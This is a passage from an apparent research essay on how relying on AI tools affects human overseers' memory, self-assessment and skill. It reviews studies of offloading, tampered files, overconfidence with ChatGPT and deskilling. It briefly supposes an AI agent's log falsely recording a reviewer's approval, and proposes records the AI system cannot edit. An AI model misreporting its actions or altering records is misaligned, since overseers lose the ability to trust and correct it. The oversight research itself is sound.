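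The fourth experiment led to the popular claim that people now remember where to find information instead of the information itself. Participants recalled 23% of the statements and 49% of the folders that held them. But the comparison was uneven because the researchers gave a hint only when they asked about the folders ("What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?").

The British Psychological Society pointed out that the experiments did not involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. This is a fair objection to the headlines about Google, but it matters less for oversight, where the question is what happens when people rely on any external store of information, old or new.

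Later work supports the memory finding. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) cites several experiments in which people who expected to have their notes at the test recalled less from memory than people who did not. The effect seems to depend on trust in the storage. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they thought the saving process was reliable.

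Offloading may also change the kinds of mistakes people make. Lu, Kelly and Risko, in *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, had people write down lists of words that all pointed to one missing word. A list might contain "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep". People who expected to keep their lists were more likely to falsely remember the missing word. One explanation is that they remembered the theme but not the details. This would make checking harder, because an error that fits the theme will feel familiar.

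### What people do with the effort they save

Forgetting what a saved file contains can be sensible. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm had people study a list of words, save it or not, and then study a second list. People remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm explains that people stop putting effort into the saved material and can use that effort on what comes next. The benefit disappeared when participants had seen saving fail or when the first list was too short to interfere with the second.

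*Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) reports that saving also helped people with demanding tasks that came afterwards, and Fellers and Storm (2024) found a benefit even when people saved only some of the items on a list. But the effect depends on how memory is tested. *Digital amnesia*, a 2026 paper on screenshots, found no benefit for later material when a recognition test mixed old and new items. It notes that earlier benefits appeared when people recalled the unsaved items first. Saving may therefore help partly by keeping the old list from interfering with memory for the new one, which is a narrower benefit than a general gain in mental capacity.

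*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) gives the most detailed picture of the trade-off, reporting three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied an arrangement of pictures from one window on a tablet to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorize several pictures per look, or they could offload by looking often and relying on the screen instead of their memory.

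In the first experiment, half of the participants had to wait two seconds each time they opened the window with the original. They opened it 2.3 times per pattern on average, compared with 3.6 times for those who did not have to wait. The group without the delay finished each pattern about six seconds sooner, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time, and made no more errors. But in a later surprise test, that group put 5.9 of 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the group with the delay, so judging the groups only on speed and errors would have favored the one that learned less.

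In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a memory test was coming. With patterns of eight pictures, these participants later placed about one more picture correctly than the others, whether or not there was a delay. They also looked at the original less often. The third experiment went back to 12 pictures and forced half of the participants to offload as much as possible by letting them place only one picture per look. The table shows how many pictures participants later put in the right place and, in brackets, how long they took to copy a pattern.

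| How people copied | Not told of the memory test | Told of the memory test |
|---|---|---|
| As they chose | 4.7 (43 seconds) | 5.2 (45 seconds) |
| One picture per look | 1.8 (35 seconds) | 4.2 (45 seconds) |

Knowing about the test prevented most of the memory loss from forced offloading. The gap between the two ways of copying shrank from 2.9 pictures to 1.0, which could be chance, although the forced group was still reliably worse at recognizing which pictures had appeared. Participants who knew about the test managed this by taking ten seconds longer per pattern, and the forced method lost its whole advantage in speed. An employer who wants reviewers to remember what an AI system did would presumably have to give up some of the time the system saves.

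However, the evidence that a warning helps is mixed. In the third experiment, a warning made no reliable difference among people who could copy as they chose, and telling Sparrow's participants to remember did not help them. People may also be slow to give up an aid. *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper, cites studies in which people offloaded more than they needed to, and offloaded more if the experimenters had previously allowed it.

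### When somebody alters the record

Someone who relies on a record has to decide whether to accept what it contains. In 2019, Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested how well people do this by secretly changing participants' files (*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*).

Participants heard a list of about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a computer file. The screen then went dark, and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated how confident they were in each. A researcher left the file unchanged in the first three rounds but added a word to it in the fourth, while the participant was counting.

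All 72 participants in the first experiment wrote down the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%. They may have thought their job was to copy the file. Still, when the added word was in the middle of the list, average confidence in it was 79%, compared with about 90% for genuine words. When asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of this group showed no sign of having noticed the added word. The researchers then said they might have added a word and asked participants to pick it out. Only 28% could do so when it was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

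The third experiment, with 120 people, removed the ambiguity about copying by asking about each word separately. With the file in front of them, people said the added word was on the original list 78% of the time. Later, without the file, the same people accepted only 4% of completely new words. They were able to reject unfamiliar words, but accepted the added word because it was in their own file.

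In an exploratory analysis, people took about 1.6 seconds to accept an added word in the middle of the list, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same position. Some of those who accepted an added word probably sensed that something was wrong but relied on the file anyway.

The altered file also changed what people remembered. In the second experiment, 40 people took a surprise recognition test without their files. They said the added word had been on the final list 60% of the time, almost as often as they said so of genuine words (66%). In the third experiment, the figures were about 48% and 70%. Part of this is ordinary confusion about sources, since participants had just read the added word in their file, and they also misidentified more than a third of the words from the previous list as being on the final one. Even so, once a reviewer has read a false record, her memory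 is no longer independent evidence against it. If an AI agent's log wrongly records that she approved a change on Tuesday, and she is asked about it a week later, she may only remember what she read in the log.

Pereira and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the problem. In one online experiment, 160 people went through two altered lists in a row. After the first, the researchers told half of them what they had done. If leaving out the added word counts as detecting an error, and leaving out the genuine word just before it counts as a false alarm, then the sensitivity measure d′ can be worked out from the published rates:

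| Group | Added word left out | Genuine word left out | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told, first altered list | 22% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Told, second altered list | 59% | 10% | 1.51 |
| Not told, first altered list | 35% | 6% | 1.17 |
| Not told, second altered list | 42% | 12% | 0.97 |

The two groups started at different levels, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But warned people left out far more of the added words and hardly any more of the genuine ones, so the warning didn't just make them suspicious of everything. Some of them must either have been able to detect the false word all along but not tried, or have started to pay more attention to the next list. Either way, this looks more like automation bias than a lost ability, and a warning is an easy way to partly remedy it. Even so, 41% of the people who had just learned that someone had tampered with their file still wrote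 down the next false word.

Another experiment varied what people expected while they were learning. Pereira and colleagues told half of 160 new participants that they would not get their file back for the final list, then gave it to everyone. Of those who had expected not to have the file, 44% wrote down the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected to have it. The group that had not expected the file was also better at picking out the added word when asked (75% compared with 54%). The likely reason is that they had made more effort to learn the list, although getting the file back unexpectedly may have made them more wary.

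Participants in these experiments had typed the words themselves less than a minute earlier, which makes changes easier to detect than at work, where an overseer may return to a record after months. But nothing was at stake, and students in a laboratory have little reason to suspect their own files, which makes detection harder. The estimates are also noisy because each person saw only one or two alterations. For example, average confidence in a word added to the middle of the list was 79% in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

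### Essays written with a chatbot

Unlike a file, which holds what a person put into it, a chatbot produces material the person may never have thought about, so there may be no memory to lose. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine, or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

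The difference is large even for such a small sample, but it's easy to read too much into it. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted, whether the pasted ones came from ChatGPT or a friend. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question, much as Grinschgl and colleagues' participants remembered more when they knew they would be tested. Claims about lasting harm rest mostly on a fourth session, in which only 18 people switched between writing with and without ChatGPT. Critics have also objected to the analysis of the brain recordings, which drew most of the publicity.

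The main limitation for oversight is that asking people to quote an essay doesn't test whether they can check it. Someone who can't repeat a single sentence of an essay might still notice at once that its argument is wrong. A more useful experiment would borrow Risko's method by changing a claim in the finished essay, returning the essay to its author, and counting how often people in each group object.

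### Which losses matter to a checker

The engineer reviewing the refund code does not need to have memorized the policy, because she can look up the rule in a minute if she suspects that the exchange rate may be wrong. But she has to already know enough to suspect it, or she will see no reason to open the policy.

The words in Risko and colleagues' lists were unrelated, so participants could only rely on their memory of a list to notice an added word. The researchers suspected that in a list of words about sleep, an added "apple" would have been easier to notice, while an added "sleep" would have been missed. Similarly, knowing a subject helps an overseer notice errors that don't fit with what they know, but gives little protection against a false detail that does fit.

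The memory losses in these experiments matter directly for details of that second kind, such as what a client agreed to or which files an agent was allowed to touch. The overseer's own memory may be her only way of knowing that the record has changed. Training her memory would take a lot of effort. A copy of the record that the AI system cannot edit would work better, as long as someone compares the two.

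A copy can't replace an understanding of why refunds go wrong, and none of these experiments measured whether offloading weakens it. They tested memory for particular items over minutes or, at most, about an hour. Someone who already understands refunds could offload thousands of details and probably remain a good checker. The greater risk is never-skilling, where people never develop that understanding in the first place, especially since people who look things up tend to overrate what they know unaided. A trial in which programmers learned Trio, a Python library, with or without an AI assistant comes closer to testing that risk, because it measured what they understood afterwards.

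## Can people tell how much of their competence comes from the tool?

The engineer can read the refund code slowly, ask someone in finance or hand the review to another person, and she chooses based on how well she thinks she understands the code. She makes this choice dozens of times a day and nobody else can make it for her, so her view of her own ability determines how much checking gets done.

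Losing a skill to a tool would be less dangerous if people noticed the loss. They could then practise, or at least stop approving work they can no longer judge.

### Two ways to misjudge oneself

People can overestimate how well they do overall. They can also fail to tell which of their answers are right, even when they don't overestimate themselves overall.

Suppose two reviewers each judge ten code changes and get seven right. The first is 95% sure of each judgement she gets right and 85% sure of each one she gets wrong. Her average confidence is 92%, so she overrates herself by 22 percentage points. But the three changes she is least sure of are the three she misjudged, so if she hands those to a colleague, she hands over all her mistakes. The second reviewer is 70% sure of every judgement. His average confidence matches his score, but he can't tell which three changes to hand over. A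 manager who only compared average confidence with the score would prefer him, although she is the safer reviewer.

Psychologists often measure the second ability with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first reviewer has an AUC of 1 and the second has 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. *Position* (2026), a paper on metacognition in AI systems, draws on work by Fleming and Lau and warns that researchers can confuse the two kinds of error if they don't measure them separately. Many studies of inflated self-assessment measure only the first kind.

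### Looking things up and feeling knowledgeable

Most of the early evidence concerns search engines. In nine experiments, Matthew Fisher, Mariam Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found that people who had searched online for explanations, such as how a zipper works, rated their own knowledge higher than people who had not. They did so even for subjects they had not searched for, and even when the search had turned up nothing useful. The act of searching, and not only the information it produced, seems to have made people feel knowledgeable.

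A rating on a scale is hard to check because there is no known correct rating, but a prediction can be compared with a later score. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions were more confident in their own memory and overestimated how well they would do on later questions without the internet. Ward's explanation is that a search engine often delivers the answer before people have finished searching their own memory, so they never find out that they didn't know it.

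PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one of the experiments, which tested this confusion directly. Participants saw 70 questions, 50 of which they had seen before, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. People who had used Google made more mistakes than people who had used Wikipedia, and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online. An engineer who has forgotten that the AI reviewer explained a currency rule to her may likewise think she would have spotted it herself.

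Part of the gap between searchers and non-searchers may arise because the comparison group usually has to struggle through difficult questions unaided, which is humbling. In two experiments, *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found that people lowered their estimates of their own knowledge, memory and intelligence after a hard general knowledge test. If searching only spares people this experience, it preserves their opinion of themselves rather than inflating it. The result would be much the same for an overseer, since someone who always has an assistant available is also spared reminders of what she doesn't know.

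That explanation can't account for all of the findings. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect across four experiments in which the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. This group had nothing to struggle with, yet still rated their ability to explain lower than the searchers did. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's judgements of their own knowledge. Their conference poster is weaker evidence than several published sets of experiments, but it suggests that the effect depends on the details of the task.

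### Overrating answers written with ChatGPT

A chatbot provides an answer, while a search engine provides material that the user still has to turn into one. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to use ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people in earlier research who had taken the problems without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. *The ChatGPT confidence gap* puts the typical guess at about 17 out of 20 and the real score at about 13.

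The first study compared participants with an outside group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, half of the participants worked with AI and half without, and the researchers offered them extra money for judging their own performance accurately. This incentive makes it hard to attribute the overestimate to boasting or carelessness. People often sent ChatGPT a single prompt and accepted the answer, which gave them few chances to notice its mistakes.

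Without AI, the weakest performers on this kind of task usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. When people used ChatGPT, however, weak and strong performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. An employer could in principle correct for this by subtracting four points from everyone's guess, but that correction would hold only for these problems and this version of ChatGPT. Working out a new one would require testing people again.

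Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is awkward for regulators who hope that AI literacy will produce good overseers. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI systems. Another possible explanation is that AI literacy questionnaires usually ask people to rate themselves, and people who rate themselves highly on one thing tend to do so on others. The correlation doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

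These participants were judging answers they had produced with ChatGPT. Someone who guesses 17 and scores 13 has mostly failed to catch ChatGPT's mistakes. We can't infer from her guess what she thinks she could score alone.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested this, with more reassuring results. Its 704 participants were split into five groups. One worked without AI, one used an ordinary AI assistant, and three used an assistant with feedback, rewards or both. Participants predicted their scores on a final six-question test taken without AI. On average, all five groups slightly underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with the ordinary assistant. The differences among groups were not statistically significant.

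This is evidence against the idea that using an assistant always leaves people with an inflated view of what they can do alone, but it is not strong evidence that an assistant has no effect. The gap between the group without AI and the group with the ordinary assistant is 0.4 questions, about twice its standard error, and is in the direction we would expect if AI users overestimated their scores. That is one comparison picked out of several, so the gap may be due to chance.

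The experiment also measured how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is the ability that matters most to an overseer. The AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant, again not a reliable difference. This measurement is noisy because the AUC is undefined for anyone who got everything right or everything wrong, and with only six questions that excluded about 300 of the 704 participants.

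### Confidence when the assistant is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when the assistant was right. Participants attempted seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

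People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, but when they did and its advice was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any thought. It is a severe form of automation bias and doesn't show that people have lost skill.

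Average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the assistant. Confidence didn't reliably fall as the assistant gave more wrong answers. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so people who had it were right on roughly 51% of the puzzles. The assistant therefore raised accuracy by five or six percentage points and confidence by almost twelve. By this rough comparison of confidence with accuracy, people working alone were already overconfident by about 20 points, and the assistant added about six more.

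In the third experiment, 450 people reported their confidence after every puzzle. When they had the assistant available, they were right 74.4% of the time if the assistant was accurate and 37.7% if it was wrong, but their average confidence was practically the same in both cases.

Confidence was still weakly related to accuracy. For every ten points of extra confidence, the odds of a right answer were about 22% higher. If someone with 70% confidence had an even chance of being right on a puzzle, someone with 100% confidence would have only about a 64% chance on the same puzzle. A reviewer with this much self-knowledge would do somewhat better by rechecking the items she felt least sure of, but many of her errors would be among the items she felt certain about. Confident programmers have also missed defects in AI-written code that produced no error message.

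Shaw and Nave then paid half of these participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. We can treat rejecting wrong advice as detecting an error and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, and work out d′ from the published rates for the puzzles on which people opened the chat:

| Group | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
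| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

People who had money at stake and could see their mistakes rejected more of the bad advice and less of the good, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more often than not, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. At work, feedback is harder to provide than money, because an engineer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it for months, if ever.

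The puzzles are an unusually hard test in one respect, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. An AI error that clashes with a person's first thought should be easier to doubt. However, a capable model's errors may well be the plausible kind, because its developers will have trained away many of the implausible ones.

### Developers judging their own speed

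Professionals doing familiar work can also misjudge what a tool contributes. In early 2025, the research organisation METR let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of tasks from their own projects. The developers knew the code and had done such tasks for years. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

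The slowdown did not reappear in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

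Doubts about people's estimates remain. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

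These results concern speed, and a developer who misjudges her speed may still be a good judge of whether code is correct. But both judgements require her to imagine how the same work would have gone without the tool. The developers in the first trial had regular experience of working with and without AI, but many in the second were unwilling to work without it even when METR paid them $50 an hour. As people stop working without AI, they lose the comparison that could correct their estimates, and researchers find it harder to make that comparison for them.

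### Can skill fade without the person noticing?

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could hide a loss of skill from the person who suffers it. Someone who gives up the piano for ten years knows that she hasn't played and expects to be worse. A surgeon with an AI assistant keeps operating, but she may no longer practise choosing the technique or finding her way through difficult anatomy. Her operations still succeed, which surgeons normally take as proof of their skill.

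They similarly argue that a trainee whose AI assistant performs well will see her results improve quickly and may mistake this for learning. The gap between her results and her own skill appears only when the assistant is unavailable.

The argument is plausible, and it explains why good results are poor evidence of unaided skill. But Macnamara and colleagues offered it as a theory, without data, and wrote in 2024 that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. To test it, researchers would have to do everything a study of deskilling requires and also ask people to predict their unaided score before each test. If the theory is right, the AI users' scores would fall while their predictions stayed the same.

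None of the experiments above did this. Ward's comes closest to showing that people misjudge what they can do alone, but it compared groups after a short exposure and did not track a decline. *Designing Against Deskilling* measured people's predictions of their unaided scores and found no clear difference. The endoscopy study found that doctors detected fewer lesions without AI after they had become used to it, but it did not measure what they believed about their own ability.

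Some evidence also suggests that people can notice a loss of skill. Several engineers Anthropic interviewed worried about their skills, and one said that some had gone. So the claim that nobody notices is probably false. But people may still notice the decline late, or notice the loss of something conspicuous like programming syntax while missing a loss of judgement. We can't tell from the interviews, because nobody measured the engineers' skills.

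### An AI that made people less sure

Working with an AI can also improve people's judgement of themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. In the last phase, they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI.

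The AI was right about 94% of the time in all three versions of the experiment, but each version presented its certainty differently. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and so were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdicts.

Participants started out overconfident. Nearly half of their probability estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. Calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who saw the cautious AI. This means the typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups. An honest, well-calibrated AI taught people almost nothing about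 their own uncertainty, perhaps because its justified confidence looked much like their overconfidence.

The cautious AI improved only one of the two kinds of self-knowledge. Its users became less confident across the board, like the first reviewer in the earlier example learning to say 75% instead of 95%, but they didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, and there was no sign that the cautious AI helped people tell blasts from other cells any better than the other versions did. Lower confidence is useful because it makes an overseer more likely to ask for help, but it doesn't help her decide when to ask.

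The mechanism that probably produced the improvement can also make calibration worse. The researchers cite work by Li and colleagues (2025), in which people's confidence drifted towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with. The drift worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident. Users may therefore become less confident with a cautious assistant and more confident with a confident one, whatever their own ability. The November experiment was also a single session of about an hour, so the improvement may not last, and nobody has shown that it would carry over to experienced reviewers or to code.

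### What an overseer's own report is worth

Employers should not rely on overseers to report their own loss of skill. People overrated the work they did with ChatGPT even when they were paid to assess it accurately, and experienced developers misjudged whether a tool helped or hindered them. The evidence that people overrate their unaided ability is more mixed. Self-reports would work only if people noticed a gradual loss of skill, which nobody has directly tested.

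A report of trouble still deserves attention. An engineer who says she can no longer follow the payment code gains little by saying so, and is probably right. An engineer who says all is well may have caught every error, or may have spent a year approving code that an AI reviewer had already cleaned up, and the year would have felt much the same to her. If she reviewed nothing without the AI that year, she has no recent failures to remember and no basis for judging her own skill. She and her employer can find out only by having her review some code without it, including code that someone else knows is wrong.

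## Do people who learn a task with AI acquire the skill to check it?

A new engineer could fail this kind of review test without having lost any skill, because she may never have learned where refunds go wrong. Researchers test for this never-skilling by picking something no participant knows, having some people learn it with an AI and others without, then testing everyone unaided.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

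Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once, such as fetching data from one server while it waits for another. This style of programming, called asynchronous, has its own typical mistakes, so even a good programmer has something to learn.

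Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid each participant a flat $150.

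Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio, because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing, since anyone can look up syntax.

The AI group scored about 50% and the group without AI about 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

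The AI users saved little time in return. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, and chance could easily explain the difference. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, probably because people without AI had more bugs to fix. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others involved the ideas behind Trio. For example, Python prints a warning when a programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets the instruction to wait for it. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to work out how Trio runs such functions. People whose code worked the first time had no reason to work this out. In the same way, an engineer who once had to find out why her own refunds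 didn't balance will probably remember to check the exchange rate.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types and did not vary how many errors people encountered.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
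|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
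| Iterative AI debugging | Had the AI check or repair their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Because participants chose their own pattern, the table can't show that asking the assistant for explanations helps people learn. A programmer who already half understands asynchronous code can get by on a few conceptual questions, while one who is lost may keep pasting error messages into the chat. The people who spent 31 minutes debugging with the AI and scored 24% seem to have been lost.

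The groups are also very small, and the one with the best score had only two people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, notes that Shen and Tamkin reported no formal test of where the effect was concentrated. Anthropic also says the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

Nine people pasted the AI's code into their file and nine typed it out by hand, although this too was their own choice. Those who typed took longer but had similar quiz scores. Slowing people down may therefore do little for learning if they spend the extra time copying.

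The trial was a single session of about an hour, and participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks. They had little reason to care about Trio once they had been paid. The assistant was a 2024 chat model that they had to ask for each piece of code. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from coding agents, which leave people with even less to do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

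Among students who used the agent, those with weak programming knowledge handed in code as accurate as the stronger students' code but understood less of it, so an employer who judged trainees only by their finished code would miss the difference. Careful reviewing may have helped a little. Seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. The careful reviewers also tended to know more beforehand, yet they still scored below the average chatbot user.

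The agent users realized that they understood less, rating their own understanding lower than the chatbot users rated theirs, but they still preferred the agent. The experiment compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, so it doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working alone.

### Giving up when the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials, with 1,222 people in total, in which the researchers took the AI assistant away without warning. In two trials, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test.

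At first, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers.

| Trial | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
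|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by submitting its answers. The AI group kept 97% of its members, compared with 74% for the control group, so the control group had probably lost many of its weakest members.

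The second trial fixed this by excluding people based on a short pretest without AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second trial how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's results. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so asking for answers may have caused the difference.

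The remaining 12% give a reason for doubt. They had the assistant but said they had not used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than people who never had it. An assistant they didn't use could not have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at maths or more determined from the start, and three easy pretest problems were too few to reveal it. People who ask for hints could differ from people who ask for answers in the same way.

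### Lost learning and lost persistence

The participants were adults who had presumably learned fractions at school, and about ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them forget. But the AI users may have missed some useful practice, which would be lost learning, as in the Trio trial. The control group worked through eleven or twelve problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many AI users just got answers from the chatbot.

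They may also have become less persistent, so that they can still do the task but are less willing to. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working one out by hand feel like more trouble than before.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much skipping contributed to the gap. In the second fraction trial, former AI users solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the control group. If they had attempted as many problems as the control group and still solved 79% of them, they would have solved about 73% of all the problems instead of 71%. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly 2 points of the 6-point gap. In the reading trial, it accounts for nearly half of the gap.

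Those shares are only a rough measure of lost persistence. People tend to skip problems they would have got wrong anyway, so the calculation may exaggerate the effect of skipping. But someone who has lost interest can also type a careless answer, which looks like a lack of skill.

The sudden loss of the tool may also explain part of the gap. In the second and third trials, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar too and later took it away, so that everyone saw the same change on the screen. But that sidebar contained only solutions people had already seen or general test tips, so few would have minded losing it, whereas losing GPT-5 halfway through is more annoying. Testing people again the next day would help separate a brief reaction from a lasting effect, but the researchers tested them only immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

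Shen and Tamkin's result is less open to this objection, because both groups moved from coding to a quiz, and the quiz covered ideas that were new to everyone. Lower effort may still have contributed. Some AI users said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to Trio.

Lost persistence and lost learning call for different responses in an overseer. An engineer who has lost persistence still knows how to check a refund, and a reward or a good night's sleep may be enough to make her do it properly. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. An engineer who never learned how exchange rates affect refunds could spend all afternoon checking faulty code and still approve it. But lost persistence can turn into lost learning if a trainee keeps giving up whenever she has to work something out.

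### Workers who seem to have learned from the AI

The best-known contrary evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and the less experienced and less skilled workers improved most.

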